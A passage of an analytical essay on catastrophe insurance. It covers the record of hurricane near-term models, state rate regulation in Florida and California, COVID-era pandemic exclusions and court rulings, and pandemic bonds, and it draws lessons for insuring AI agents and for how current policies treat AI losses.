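Insurers mainly care about storms that reach land. For these, each scientist assigned probabilities to several possible landfall rates, and RMS averaged the answers. The result was about 2.1 hurricanes a year reaching the United States, compared with an average of 1.7 since 1900. The estimated rate was 35% above the long-term average for major hurricanes and 20% above it for weaker ones. As a check, RMS multiplied the 3.9 major Atlantic hurricanes a year by 27%, the share that had historically reached the US coast at that strength,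 and got about one a year, close to the panel's 0.9. But the share was only about 10% from 1995 to 2003, so more major hurricanes in the Atlantic did not reliably mean more reaching the US coast.

The scientists' estimates for major landfalls differed by less than 5%, which may have made the forecast look more precise than it was. At 0.9 a year, the expected number over five years is 4.5, and chance alone would typically move the actual number up or down by nearly half.

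RMS put the new rates into its model in 2006. Clark (2009) reports that they raised the model's average yearly losses by about 40% nationwide, and by closer to 50% in Florida, the Gulf and the Southeast. AIR and a third company, EQECAT, released near-term models the same year, with increases of 40% and about 36% respectively.

### What the storms did

PropertyCasualty360 reported the results in January 2011, from a study by Clark, who by then ran a consulting firm that competed with the modelers.

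| Insured US hurricane losses, 2006–2010 | Total |
|---|---|
| AIR's near-term model | $60.4 billion |
| RMS's near-term model | $67.2 billion |
| EQECAT's near-term model | $68.2 billion |
| Actual | $15.2 billion |

RMS replied that critics had misunderstood the forecast. In Bernews' *RMS Rejects Hurricane Model Criticisms* (2011), the company said it had estimated the average over many possible five-year periods, and that the actual period was "just one sample from a broad distribution". Clark agreed that five years were too few to judge the forecast by, but she thought this was why nobody should make five-year forecasts.

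RMS's defense has some merit, because the long-term models would also have greatly overestimated losses. They put average losses at about $10 billion a year, or $50 billion over the period. RMS overestimated losses by $52 billion, and would still have overestimated them by about $35 billion if it had kept using the historical average. The new storm rates account for the other $17 billion.

The number of storms is a fairer test than dollar losses, which a single hurricane can dominate. Four hurricanes reached the United States from 2006 to 2010, all of them before 2009. The chance of four or fewer was about 2% at RMS's forecast rate of 2.1 a year and about 7% at the old rate of 1.7. A count of exactly four is roughly three times as likely at the old rate, which is a reason to doubt the forecast but not nearly enough to refute it. Telling the two rates apart with reasonable confidence would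 take about 40 years of storms.

EQECAT's David Smith offered a different defense in replies that PropertyCasualty360 (2011) printed. He said losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010, but about $15 billion a year if 2004 and 2005 are included, which is more than the models predicted. However, the companies had changed their models because of the losses in 2004 and 2005, so including those years in the test gives the forecasters credit for storms they had already seen.

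RMS's chief executive, Hemant Shah, argued that the forecast had stayed "remarkably consistent" even though 17 experts had taken part over the years. Roger Pielke, who served on a panel in 2008, looked into why and wrote in *RMS Responds to the Sarasota Herald-Tribune* (Pielke, 2010) that the results depended on the company's method and had little to do with the choice of experts. If he was right, repeating the exercise with new experts provided very little new evidence.

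The companies responded differently to doubts about their forecasts. In 2007, AIR replaced its five-year forecast of sea temperatures with data from past years when the ocean was warm, which cut its increase from 40% to 16%. RMS kept forecasting but moved from panels to a combination of statistical models. Casualty Actuarial Society (2013) slides show that one of these was the long-term average. About 12 years after the launch, RMS said in InsuranceERM's *RMS responds to AIR's attack on hurricane risk modelling* that, over the previous 50 years, its method would have predicted five-year activity better than the long-term average. This is better evidence than one five-year result, but it comes from RMS, whose modelers already knew when activity had risen and fallen. Those 50 years also included only two or three such changes, so a method can fit them partly by luck.

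### Florida approves the models one at a time

Insurance regulators had to decide whether homeowners' premiums should reflect the forecast. Florida's commission sent its professional team to examine RMS's model in 2007. Commission member Howard Eagelfeld told Claims Journal (2007) that the team had concerns about how RMS chose its meteorologists and about some of the questions it asked them. He said the team also could not verify that eliciting their views was an acceptable technique. RMS withdrew the model in May.

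A month later the commission accepted a version that used the plain average since 1900. In *RMS Revised Storm Model Gets Florida Okay* (Hays, 2007), RMS said it still recommended the higher rates for managing risk. Reinsurers faced less regulation and could use those rates in their prices. A Florida insurer could therefore pay for reinsurance priced on the higher rates while charging homeowners premiums based on the average since 1900.

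Consumer groups thought regulators elsewhere had been too lenient. The Consumer Federation of America said near-term models had raised estimated losses by up to 90% in some areas, and only Florida and Georgia had rejected them. Homeowners in those two states avoided paying for storms that did not come in the next few years. That doesn't make the decision right, because it would have looked reckless if the 2006 hurricane season had been as destructive as the one in 2005.

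Florida now allows models that adjust for climate change, under conditions set out in the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). A modeler may start from the official storm record for 1900 to 2024, its own corrected version, or a version adjusted for climate change. It must justify the choice with current scientific literature and, if it adjusts for climate change, report landfall rates with and without the adjustment. Experts inspect the model at the company's offices, and the commission can discuss trade secrets in closed meetings, which gives the public some protection without revealing the model to competitors.

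Karen Clark & Company's *KCC US Hurricane Model Version 4.0 Certified by the Florida Commission* (2023) announced a model that includes the effects of warming on hurricanes to date, after the firm's scientists found a shift toward more severe storms since 1900. The model is consistent with Clark's earlier position. She had always accepted that insurers should price a long-term trend if they could measure it, but she had objected to forecasting the next five years from a few active seasons.

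The approved models usually change slowly. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025) reviewed the state's public hurricane model and found that updates to the storm record had raised its estimate of average losses by 4.2%. A change in how the model treated older buildings had lowered the estimate by 3.5%, and all the updates together had raised it by 0.8%.

### California waits for the fires to enter the average

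California relied on historical averages for much longer. Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires insurers to get the state's approval before they change home insurance prices. The rules made insurers project future losses from past ones, and for catastrophes such as wildfires they had to average losses over at least 20 years.

Each new year has a weight of only 5% in a 20-year average. Suppose the expected wildfire cost per home doubles from $100 to $200 and stays there. The average would be about $125 after five years and $150 after ten. An insurer that based its wildfire prices on this average would lose money on that coverage for two decades, even if it renewed its policies every year.

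Insurers could avoid those losses by leaving, because Proposition 103 did not require them to offer cover in wildfire-prone areas, according to Insurance Journal's *California Department of Insurance Moves Modeling Regulation Proposal Forward* (2024). State Farm, the state's largest home insurer, stopped accepting new applications in May 2023. It blamed construction costs and reinsurance prices as well as growing catastrophe risk, so the 20-year average was only part of the problem. Many homeowners turned to the FAIR Plan, the state's insurer of last resort, which more than doubled its number of home policies between 2020 and 2024.

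In December 2024, California began enforcing a rule that lets insurers base wildfire prices on catastrophe models, which can reflect drier vegetation or new housing before the resulting losses appear in claims. The California Department of Insurance's *In a California “first,” Commissioner Lara announces enforcement of regulation* (2024) presented the rule as a way to expand coverage across the state.

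In return, major insurers have to cover more homes in risky areas. Their market share there must be at least 85% of their statewide share, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California regulation to increase availability of insurance in wildfire distressed areas* (2024). For example, an insurer with 10% of the California market needs at least 8.5% in those areas. Under the draft rule, as summarized in Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *California’s Proposed Regulations to Enable Catastrophe Modeling* (2024), an area qualified if it overlapped a high fire hazard zone and the FAIR Plan insured 15% of its homes, or if premiums were high and incomes were average or lower.

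Consumer Watchdog's *Catastrophe Modeling Rulemaking Comments* (2024) warned that insurers could raise prices immediately, while their commitments to cover more homes would not begin for two years. The group also objected to "black box" models, whose workings the public could not see.

Weeks after the rule took effect, the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 cost insurers roughly $40 billion. The rule's results are hard to judge because the fires would have driven insurers away under any pricing rule.

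The evidence up to late 2026 is mixed on whether insurers are returning to California. *California's insurance crisis draws a major commercial carrier back in* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Zurich committed in June to insuring more businesses in wildfire-distressed areas. In September, *After 3 Years of Retreat, Insurance Capacity Is Returning to California* (Toth, 2026) argued that home insurers were coming back too, though Toth runs a company that sells risk models. *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies* (Sumagaysay, 2026) describes an analysis that found few new policies in high-risk areas, but the state's insurance department told Sumagaysay that the rules were working.

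In *Lara Black Box Model Rules Generate $571 Million in Rate Hikes* (Balber, 2026), Consumer Watchdog reported that ten insurers had asked for $571 million in higher premiums and added about 12,000 policies, which Balber calculated as $47,000 per policy. The per-policy figure is misleading because existing customers would pay most of the increase and would keep their own cover in return. But 12,000 policies is very few for a state with millions of insured homes. That number may rise, since insurers would not yet have had to meet their commitments on the timetable Consumer Watchdog described in 2024.

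The rule may not last long enough for anyone to learn its effects, because California's incoming insurance commissioner, Jane Kim, wants the state itself to sell wildfire insurance (Ding, 2026, *New California Insurance Commissioner's Bold Plan For State-Run Wildfire Insurance*).

### Is stationarity dead?

Engineers who design dams and flood defenses had argued over the same problem. A process is stationary if its long-run pattern stays the same, even if individual years vary. In *Stationarity Is Dead* (2008), the hydrologist Christopher Milly and colleagues argued that, because of climate change, planners could no longer justify treating rivers and rainfall as stationary. They wanted planners to use models of changing probabilities instead.

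Some hydrologists replied that this could make planning worse. Lins and Cohn (2011), in *Stationarity: Wanted Dead or Alive?*, warned that natural variation over decades can look like a trend, and that a complicated model of a poorly understood change may do worse than a simple average. RMS's forecast illustrates their concern fairly well. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014) went further in *Stationarity is immortal!*, arguing that people can learn from the past only if something about the process stays the same.

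Insurers also have an easier task than dam builders, because they can change the price every year. If the risk rises by 1% a year, a dam that lasts a century will face 2.7 times its original risk by the end, but a one-year policy expires after the risk has grown by 1%. Annual contracts can largely solve the problem when the risk changes slowly.

Annual contracts help only if the estimate behind the price is also recent. If risk rises by the same 1% a year, a 20-year average is about ten years out of date and so around 10% too low, which most insurers could survive. California's insurers also sold one-year policies, but their risk seems to have risen much faster than 1% a year. Annual repricing also means that someone with a 30-year mortgage can't be sure of affording insurance in year ten.

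### Why AI agents are harder to model

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis's argument helps explain why catastrophe models work. When RMS raised its estimates of storm frequency, it could keep most of the rest of its model, because a 120 mph wind does about as much damage to a given roof as it did in 1992 and the insurer knows where the houses are. With AI agents, every part of the model except the policy terms can change within a year.

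| Part of the model | Hurricanes | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Events and their rates | Rates move slowly, and experts argue over changes of 20% to 35% | A new model or a new kind of attack can change failure rates within weeks |
| Property exposed | Buildings with known addresses and rebuilding costs | Whatever systems the customer lets the agent reach, which it can change at any time |
| Damage at a given intensity | Engineers can measure it, and it changes as builders improve houses | The same mistake may cost nothing or ruin a business, depending on backups, customers and the law |
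| Policy terms | Written for hurricanes | Often silent on AI |

PocketOS might not have survived the same deletion without its cloud host's backups. An insurer could not have used a table of past deletions to predict which outcome would occur.

Errors in different parts of a model also multiply. In the three-storm example, making the two rarer storms 30% more frequent raised average losses from $0.50 billion to $0.62 billion. If the value of the exposed property and the share destroyed had each risen by 30% as well, the average would have been about $1.05 billion, more than double the original.

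Reweighting also works only for events on the list, so a catastrophe model can have the same gaps as the government's nuclear study. Leaving out a $30 billion event with a rate of 0.01 would understate average losses by $0.3 billion, and changing the other rates would not reveal the omission. Hurricane modelers can check their lists against more than a century of storms, but insurers of AI agents have no comparable record.

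AI agents are easier to model than hurricanes in one respect, because small agent failures are common, both in tests and at work. An insurer can therefore learn fairly quickly if its estimate of ordinary losses is wrong. Only one or two hurricanes reach the United States in a typical year, too few for anyone to tell whether RMS was right.

### Which practices insurers of AI could borrow

Scenario sets look like the most useful method for AI insurers to copy. Clark has recommended that insurers apply a fixed set of events to their whole portfolio and see how much each would cost. For AI, one event might be a faulty update to a widely used model. An insurer can check whether it could pay the resulting claims without knowing how likely the event is, and can reduce its exposure if it couldn't. Using the scenarios to set a price is harder because that requires probabilities.

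Using several models side by side would also help, as long as insurers don't mistake agreement for accuracy. Disagreement would at least show how uncertain the price is, but models can agree because they rely on the same evidence. In 2006 three competing companies predicted increases of about 36% to 40%, and all of them were responding to the same two hurricane seasons. Insurers of AI agents would face a similar danger if every modeler relied on the same incident database or benchmarks.

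California's rule, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 10 § 2644.4.5*, gives the commissioner discretion to allow models in other lines of insurance where historical data is limited. An insurer of AI agents could easily meet that condition, but it would still have to convince the commissioner that its model was sound.

Public review like Florida's would be valuable for AI because buyers and regulators can't otherwise tell a careful loss model from a guess. The requirement that modelers show their results with and without a disputed adjustment would be particularly easy to copy. But Florida's schedule would be far too slow. The commission published its current standards in November 2025 and plans to decide which models meet them between May and July 2027. If the length of task an AI agent can finish doubles every four months, the rate Trout and colleagues cite, it would grow about 32-fold in the 20 months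 to July 2027. Staffing could also be a problem, because five of the commission's 12 seats were vacant in November 2025, including those for experts in meteorology and statistics. A similar body for AI would probably have to approve a method for updating the estimates and then let insurers change the numbers between reviews.

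## How insurers excluded pandemics, and what happened in 2020

American insurers began excluding pandemics in 2006, after a small outbreak had cost them money, whereas hurricane insurers changed their models and mostly kept selling cover. When COVID-19 closed businesses in 2020, roughly five in six US policies for lost income had a virus exclusion.

### SARS and the 2006 virus exclusion

Business interruption insurance replaces income that a firm loses while it can't operate, typically after a fire or storm. SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003, mostly in Asia, led to such claims. California Pizza Kitchen's *Application to File Amici Curiae Brief and Amici Curiae Brief* (2023), which several restaurants filed in a dispute over COVID-19 cover, includes a Washington Post article that puts the SARS claims in the millions of dollars. The hotel chain Mandarin Oriental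 alone received $16 million.

Some Hong Kong policies covered income lost because of a "notifiable" disease within 25 miles of the insured premises. Clyde & Co's *Hong Kong Insurance Update* (2012) describes a dispute over one such clause, in which Hong Kong's top court held that cover began only when the government made SARS notifiable in late March 2003. The insurer therefore did not have to pay for earlier losses.

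In July 2006 the Insurance Services Office (ISO) filed a new exclusion, form CP 01 40 07 06, with US state regulators. It removed cover for loss or damage from "any virus, bacterium or other microorganism" that can make people ill. It applied to every part of a property policy, including cover for lost income and for closures ordered by a government. Insurers could choose whether to use it.

*New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus* (Podoshen, 2006) gives ISO's reasons for the exclusion. Property policies already excluded pollution and contamination, but some courts applied that exclusion narrowly. ISO worried that the "specter of pandemic" would lead policyholders to claim for losses that insurers had never meant to cover. The American Association of Insurance Services, which also drafts policies, filed a similar exclusion that year because of avian flu (Insurance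 Journal, 2006).

### Did the exclusion take anything away?

Regulators needed to know whether the exclusion reduced cover, because less cover might justify lower premiums. ISO told them that insurers had not paid for contamination by disease under property policies. In August 2006 a Massachusetts official asked for examples of viruses that damage property. ISO replied in November that existing policies were not meant to cover such losses, and that the exclusion reinforced this.

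Miller, Lewis and Kozak (2022) found a different view in internal ISO papers that emerged in a lawsuit. In a 2005 draft of a broader contamination exclusion, ISO gave SARS as an example and described the change as "a reduction in coverage". It later decided to describe the change as no change in coverage, apparently because the pollution exclusion was already meant to apply. Miller and colleagues also list many earlier rulings in which courts found that fumes, smoke or bacteria had caused a physical loss without altering the building.

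If cover had not changed, insurers had no reason to cut premiums, and it seems they didn't. United Policyholders (2021), a consumer group, told a court that some insurers had assured regulators that no rate decrease was due because they had never paid virus claims. *Going Viral* (Aylward, 2020) quotes a catering company's complaint that insurers had narrowed the cover without reducing premiums. These accounts all come from policyholders' side of the dispute, and some are connected. The law firm Reed Smith filed the briefs for both United Policyholders and California Pizza Kitchen, and Lewis worked on the second.

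The catering company wanted the court to void the exclusion because of what ISO had told regulators. It relied on a 1993 case in which New Jersey's Supreme Court held insurers to what they had told regulators about a pollution exclusion. Aylward, a coverage lawyer, thought this argument would fail. Most other states had rejected it, and insurers were saying the same thing in 2020 as ISO had in 2006. California's Supreme Court later agreed to consider whether a virus exclusion could be unenforceable, but Law360's *Mealey's Coronavirus* (2024) reports that the court dismissed the question.

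### Why closures are hard to pool

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 restaurants. Each has a 1% chance of closing in a given year and would lose $100,000 if it did, so expected losses are $10 million a year. If closures are independent, as with kitchen fires, about 126 restaurants close in the worst year in 200. The insurer would pay $12.6 million that year, so it needs about $2.6 million of capital beyond its expected losses.

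Now suppose that the restaurants close only when a pandemic closes all of them, again with a 1% chance each year. Expected losses are still $10 million, but the insurer has to be able to pay $1 billion, so it needs $990 million of extra capital. If its owners want the 13% return from the earlier example, the price changes dramatically:

| Yearly cost per restaurant | Independent closures | One shared cause |
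|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Return on capital | $34 | $12,870 |
| **Price before expenses** | **$1,034** | **$13,870** |

Few restaurants would pay almost $14,000 a year for a 1% chance of receiving $100,000. Reinsurers can reduce the cost by using the same capital to back other risks, such as earthquakes, that are unlikely to cause losses in the same year. But a pandemic can close businesses in every country and reduce the value of insurers' investments at the same time. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association told New York legislators that insurers cannot protect against downturns that hit the whole nation at once.

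*Consumer Behavior, the Macroeconomy and the Uninsurability of Pandemic-Related Business Income Losses* attributes COVID-19 losses to a plunge in demand, as people sensibly avoided shops. If that is right, insurance that covered only government-ordered closures would leave out much of the loss, while insurance that covered all lost income would in effect insure against a recession.

### Could insurers have paid?

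In spring 2020, lawmakers in several states considered making insurers pay despite their exclusions. The insurance trade group APCIA estimated that closures were costing businesses with fewer than 100 employees $255 billion to $431 billion a month. InsuranceNewsNet's *Property Casualty Trade Group Updates Business Interruption Analysis* put premiums for the relevant commercial property cover at $4.5 billion a month. *Analysis Says COVID-19 BI Losses Dwarf Insurance Industry Premiums* reported that all US home, car and business insurers together had about $800 billion of capital.

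APCIA used its estimate to lobby successfully against the proposals, as Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. insurers use lofty estimates to beat back coronavirus claims* describes. But the estimate appears to count losses at all small businesses, and only about 40% of small and medium-sized firms had business interruption cover, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *III*. Data from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), attached to California Pizza Kitchen's brief, shows that only 17% of policies lacked a virus exclusion. Combining these figures gives a rough idea of what insurers might have owed:

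| Small businesses counted | Losses per month | Time to use up $800 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All | $255–431 billion | 2 to 3 months |
| The 40% with business interruption cover | $102–172 billion | 5 to 8 months |
| Those with cover and no virus exclusion | $18–30 billion | 27 to 46 months |

This assumes that insured firms had average losses, and it ignores policy limits. It also treats all $800 billion as available, although the same capital also has to pay for house fires and car crashes. AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, reached a similar result for the middle row. InsuranceNewsNet's *Two Months of Retroactive Business Interruption Coverage* reports AM Best's warning that two months of forced payments could wipe out half of insurers' capital. Half of the $633 billion that AM Best considered exposed, spread over two months, would be about $160 billion a month.

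Overriding the exclusions could therefore have bankrupted many insurers. California Pizza Kitchen was probably right that making insurers pay only on policies without an exclusion would not have ruined the industry, though it could have ruined individual companies.

Judging by the same numbers, insurers seem to have charged very little for pandemic cover. If a two-month closure happened once a century, expected losses based on the middle row would be $2.0 billion to $3.4 billion a year. In the NAIC data, insurers reported only $2.4 billion of premiums specifically for business interruption from all causes. Many could not separate that premium from the price of a larger policy, so the true total was higher. Still, policyholders had paid so little for pandemic cover that a fair refund in 2006 would probably have been small.

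### How the wording held in American courts

The NAIC data covers about 7.7 million policies. Virus exclusions were in 95% of the standard packages for small businesses and 73% of other policies, and about 1.3 million policies had none. But 98% of all policies also required physical loss or damage, so an insurer that had omitted the exclusion could still use that requirement as a defense.

By the end of February 2022, the University of Pennsylvania's litigation tracker had counted about 2,227 coverage cases, 1,974 of them over business interruption, Claims Journal reported. By mid-December 2021, insurers had won more than 76% of 176 state court rulings on motions to dismiss and more than 95% of 570 federal ones. A motion to dismiss asks a judge to end a case before trial, so a policyholder that defeats one has not yet won any money.

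The exclusion could decide a case by itself. In *Wilson v. Hartford*, a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed the claim because the virus exclusion was clear, without deciding whether there had been physical loss, according to K&L Gates' *COVID-19 Insurance Coverage Developments* (2021). When a policy had no exclusion, the parties usually argued over whether a virus could damage property. A New York judge told a magazine publisher that COVID-19 "damages lungs. It does not damage printing presses", according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Where We Stand*.

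Policyholders without an exclusion did better at first. Klosinski, in *Dentist Says Virus Caused Property Damage in Insurance Suit*, cites an early tracker count in which courts had let ten of these cases continue and dismissed eight. Bender (2021), in *Update on Dismissals Without Prejudice*, examined 30 cases in which the judge had dismissed the claim but allowed the policyholder to rewrite it:

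| What the policyholder did next | Virus exclusion | No virus exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Filed a new version | 5 | 9 |
| Appealed | 6 | 1 |
| Nothing further | 8 | 1 |

These are small samples, and they probably understate how much the exclusion helped insurers. Aylward noted in June 2020 that relatively few of the nearly 500 suits filed by then involved policies with a virus exclusion, perhaps because lawyers working for a share of the payout preferred easier cases. Many businesses with the exclusion presumably never sued. The counts also depend on some judgment. *Reflections on classifying cases and decisions* (Baker, 2020) describes an Ohio order that the tracker had coded as a denial of the insurer's motion, although the judge had technically converted the motion into a different kind.

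Appeals took years and did not all favor insurers. In 2022 Vermont's Supreme Court became the first state high court to hold that a policyholder's allegations of physical loss from COVID-19 might be enough, according to Anderson Kill (2022), a law firm that represents policyholders. Most other state high courts sided with insurers, including California's in May 2024, in the case where California Pizza Kitchen had filed its brief.

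North Carolina's Supreme Court issued two decisions on the same day in December 2024 that clearly show the effect of a virus exclusion. The court ruled for a group of restaurants whose policies had no such exclusion, because "physical loss" could reasonably include losing the use of their dining rooms. It accepted that the clothing retailer Cato had also alleged a physical loss, but ruled against it because its policy excluded viral contamination.

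### Britain's disease clauses

Most British policies for small firms also required property damage, but many had extra clauses that paid if a notifiable disease occurred nearby or the authorities restricted access. Insurers refused many claims under these clauses. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates them, took eight insurers to court over 21 sample policy wordings. It estimated that the result could affect about 370,000 policyholders.

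A typical clause covered losses from a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the business. Insurers argued that cases in that area had not caused the loss, because the government would have ordered a national lockdown even without them. On this reasoning, an insurer would owe less for a disease that spread across the country than for one that stayed local.

The Supreme Court rejected the argument in January 2021. It compared the cases of COVID-19 to 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single person's push was necessary, but all of them helped cause the fall. Likewise, every case of COVID-19 that existed when the government acted was a cause of the lockdown, so a business needed only one case within its 25-mile radius.

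The court also overruled a 2010 decision on a New Orleans hotel's claim for income lost after Hurricane Katrina. Two of the justices had ruled for the insurer in that dispute, one as an arbitrator and one as a judge, and now concluded they had been wrong. So even an insurer that had studied the case law carefully could have misjudged what its clause covered.

British insurers later paid more than £1 billion in claims. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal applied the same reasoning to clauses that covered disease only at the policyholder's premises. These clauses suited local outbreaks, such as legionella in one hotel, but nothing in them clearly limited cover to such events. In the United States, the requirement for physical loss usually protected insurers even when their policies had no virus exclusion, but British insurers with disease clauses lacked this protection.

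### PathogenRX and Wimbledon

Businesses could buy pandemic cover before 2020. In May 2018 the broker Marsh, the reinsurer Munich Re and the modeling company Metabiota launched PathogenRX, which covered income lost in an epidemic. Insurance Journal's *This Insurance Would Have Helped in Coronavirus Crisis But Nobody Bought It* (2020) reports that Marsh approached hotels, casinos and sports businesses, but nobody had bought a policy before COVID-19. Inquiries then rose sharply, but Munich Re could no longer cover COVID-19 and had only limited capital for future pandemics.

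Insurance Journal describes PathogenRX as parametric, meaning that it pays when a measurement crosses a set threshold, as some hurricane cover pays at a given wind speed. This avoids arguments over phrases like "physical loss", but a business can suffer a loss without the measurement reaching the threshold. Marsh's *PathogenRX* (2021) later described the product as compensating for a demonstrable loss, with cover that buyers could limit to particular diseases, places or expenses.

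Demand may have been weak because businesses underestimated the risk, or because the price was far above expected losses, for the reasons in the restaurant example. Some firms may have expected government help, and others may have thought they were already covered. United Policyholders argued that businesses had no clear notice of the virus exclusion until 2020.

The All England Club, which runs the Wimbledon tennis tournament, did buy pandemic cover after SARS. It reportedly paid about £1.5 million a year for 17 years, and received more than £100 million when it canceled the 2020 tournament. The club could not get the same cover for 2021. Wimbledon earns most of its money in one fortnight, so its managers could easily see what a cancellation would cost. Insurers can also cover a single event much more easily than thousands of restaurants, because they can cap their total exposure at one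 known sum.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank arranged parametric pandemic cover for the world's poorest countries, and donor governments paid the premiums. It issued $320 million of bonds and signed another $105 million of similar contracts called swaps. Investors in the bonds would get their money back in July 2020 unless an outbreak met the triggers, in which case some or all of it would go to the affected countries. Gulf Times gives the interest as 6.5 percentage points above a standard bank rate on the safer bonds and 11.1 points above on the riskier ones.

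The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists what had to happen before the cover would pay for a coronavirus:

- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- at least 250 cases, with more than 20% of all cases confirmed
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank lending
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth in cases in the eligible countries

The bonds had already drawn criticism because some had not paid out in the Ebola epidemic that began in 2018, according to Profit's *World Bank pandemic bonds will funnel $196m to 64 poor countries* (2020). That epidemic killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo but barely spread to its neighbors. A separate pool of cash provided $61.4 million for Ebola outbreaks in Congo.

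COVID-19 met the growth condition last. The calculation agent, AIR Worldwide, confirmed the trigger only in mid-April 2020, after an earlier calculation that month showed that cases were not growing fast enough. The World Bank allocated the money on April 27 and finished transferring it by September 30, nine months after the first reports from Wuhan. The bank noted in its defense that the poorest countries had only 4,653 known cases when the trigger was met, or 0.62% of the world total. But this also suggests a weakness in the design, since money for controlling an outbreak is most useful before cases grow exponentially.

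The payout was $195.84 million for 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. Artemis, a news site that covers catastrophe bonds, reports that the riskier layer of bonds and swaps lost all of its $150 million. The safer layer lost 16.67% of its $275 million, the most it could lose to a coronavirus.

Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, so the cover returned about 1.8 times its cost. The buyers were lucky, and one result can't show whether the price was fair. Annual premiums were about 8.4% of the maximum cover, so buyers would break even if it paid in full once every 12 years. The World Bank did not renew the cover.

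### Who carries pandemic risk now

Insurers responded to the lawsuits with much broader exclusions, some within days of being sued. Miller and colleagues quote one that excludes any loss arising "directly or indirectly" from a communicable disease or the fear of one, even an unfounded fear. The 2006 form applied only if a virus caused the loss, so policyholders could argue that a government order had caused it instead.

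Marsh, which would earn commission on any pandemic policies sold, wanted the government to share the risk. Its executives made the case to Congress (Doyle, 2020; South, 2021), and Marsh's *Building pandemic resilience through public-private partnership* argued that a joint scheme would also encourage businesses to prepare.

The main bill was the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, which Representative Carolyn Maloney introduced in May 2020. It resembled the federal backstop for terrorism insurance. Once industry losses passed $250 million, the government would have paid 95% of each participating insurer's losses above a deductible, up to a total of $750 billion a year. The bill never got out of committee.

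Many insurers wanted the government to carry all the risk. Hartwig (2021) told senators that losses across the economy may have reached $1 trillion a month, more than 200 times the monthly premiums for commercial property insurance, and that stabilizing the economy was the federal government's job. If the government had covered 95% of losses, private insurers would mainly have sold policies and handled claims. A scheme agreed in advance could still have paid businesses by known rules, whereas Congress had to improvise in 2020. Its Paycheck Protection Program lent businesses about $800 billion and forgave most of the loans.

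The United States still has no public insurance scheme for pandemic closures. Britain ran one for live events from September 2021, but it closed a year later. A small private market has returned, and in February 2026 Munich Re's specialty arm launched a group of Lloyd's insurers to sell parametric cover. Insurance Journal (2026) lists the cover's triggers as a World Health Organization (WHO) report of a new outbreak, a WHO declaration of an emergency, and official restrictions in the covered area.

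The same article cites modelers who put the chance of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at nearly one in three within ten years. That is about 4% a year, so $1 million of cover that paid in full in such a pandemic would cost around $40,000 a year before expenses and capital. Businesses now know what a pandemic can do to them, so sales at prices like these would test demand better than PathogenRX did in 2018.

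An early exclusion mostly protected American insurers, but businesses and taxpayers still had to bear the loss. Insurers considering exclusions for AI have a reason to be more selective. A blanket exclusion would remove cover for the failure of a widely used model, which is closer to a pandemic, but also for isolated mistakes, which insurers can pool like kitchen fires. Regulators who review an AI exclusion could also ask insurers to estimate what the existing cover is worth, which ISO's 2006 filing did not do.

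## What AI policies and AI exclusions now say

In January 2026, ISO, which had drafted the virus exclusion 20 years earlier, gave American insurers a standard set of AI exclusions. A smaller group of insurers now sells affirmative coverage, which explicitly promises to pay for AI losses. *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI. When an AI agent makes a mistake, the amount a business can recover therefore often depends on policy wording that is older than AI agents.

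### Why older policies may cover AI losses

Liability policies usually define what they cover by the kind of harm, whatever tool caused it. If an accountant gives a client bad tax advice, professional liability insurance covers the client's claim whether the mistake came from a junior colleague or a chatbot. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026), which advises policyholders, gives other examples: general liability may cover an accident involving a self-driving car, and employment practices liability, which covers claims by workers and job applicants, may cover discrimination by a hiring tool.

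Underwriters at Lloyd's seem only moderately worried about this silent coverage. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), their trade body, received 144 responses to a survey covering 65 loss scenarios, but only four scenarios drew enough answers to report. Bad professional advice from an AI system scored 2.8 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.8 for the size of the loss. An outage caused by a malfunctioning AI system scored 3.4 for plausibility and 2.9 for size. On professional advice, 58% thought a loss might use up the full policy limit, but no scenario had more than 19 responses, so that is at most about 11 people.

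Underwriters' confidence in their policyholders may have little basis. Across all scenarios, only 18% of responses rated policyholders' AI risk management as inadequate. For professional advice the figure was 11%, yet a third of respondents didn't know whether policyholders tested their AI systems properly. The LMA acknowledges that insurers collect little information on AI use when they sell a policy and have few claims to learn from. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) cites a Gallagher survey in which one in five insurance professionals said they had policyholders who had already suffered AI-related losses.

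### How Britain dealt with silent cyber coverage

Insurers had the same problem with hacking. Property and liability policies from before the internet neither explicitly covered nor excluded cyberattacks, so insurers could owe large payouts for a risk they had never priced. In *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017), Britain's insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, told insurers to identify, quantify and manage this "silent" risk as well as the cyber risk they covered explicitly.

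Insurers were slow to address silent cyber risk. Intelligent Insurer's *PRA sets out plans for regulating ‘silent cyber’ in 2019* (2019) reports that a survey by the regulator found insurers still had more to do, and that insurers blamed market conditions and pressure from brokers. Competition makes it hard for one insurer to act alone, because a customer who sees a new exclusion can move to a rival whose policy is still silent on the risk.

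Lloyd's removed that obstacle in July 2019 by requiring every policy in its market to either exclude cyber losses or expressly cover them. The rule applied first to property damage, then to liability and reinsurance. Insurers could comply by excluding all cyber losses.

The cyber rule also partly settled how policies at Lloyd's treat AI, perhaps by accident. The Lloyd's Market Association treats AI as a type of software, so AI falls within the definition of "computer system" in its model cyber clauses. A policy with a full cyber exclusion may therefore already exclude an AI error, even if it never mentions AI.

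### What the ISO endorsements remove

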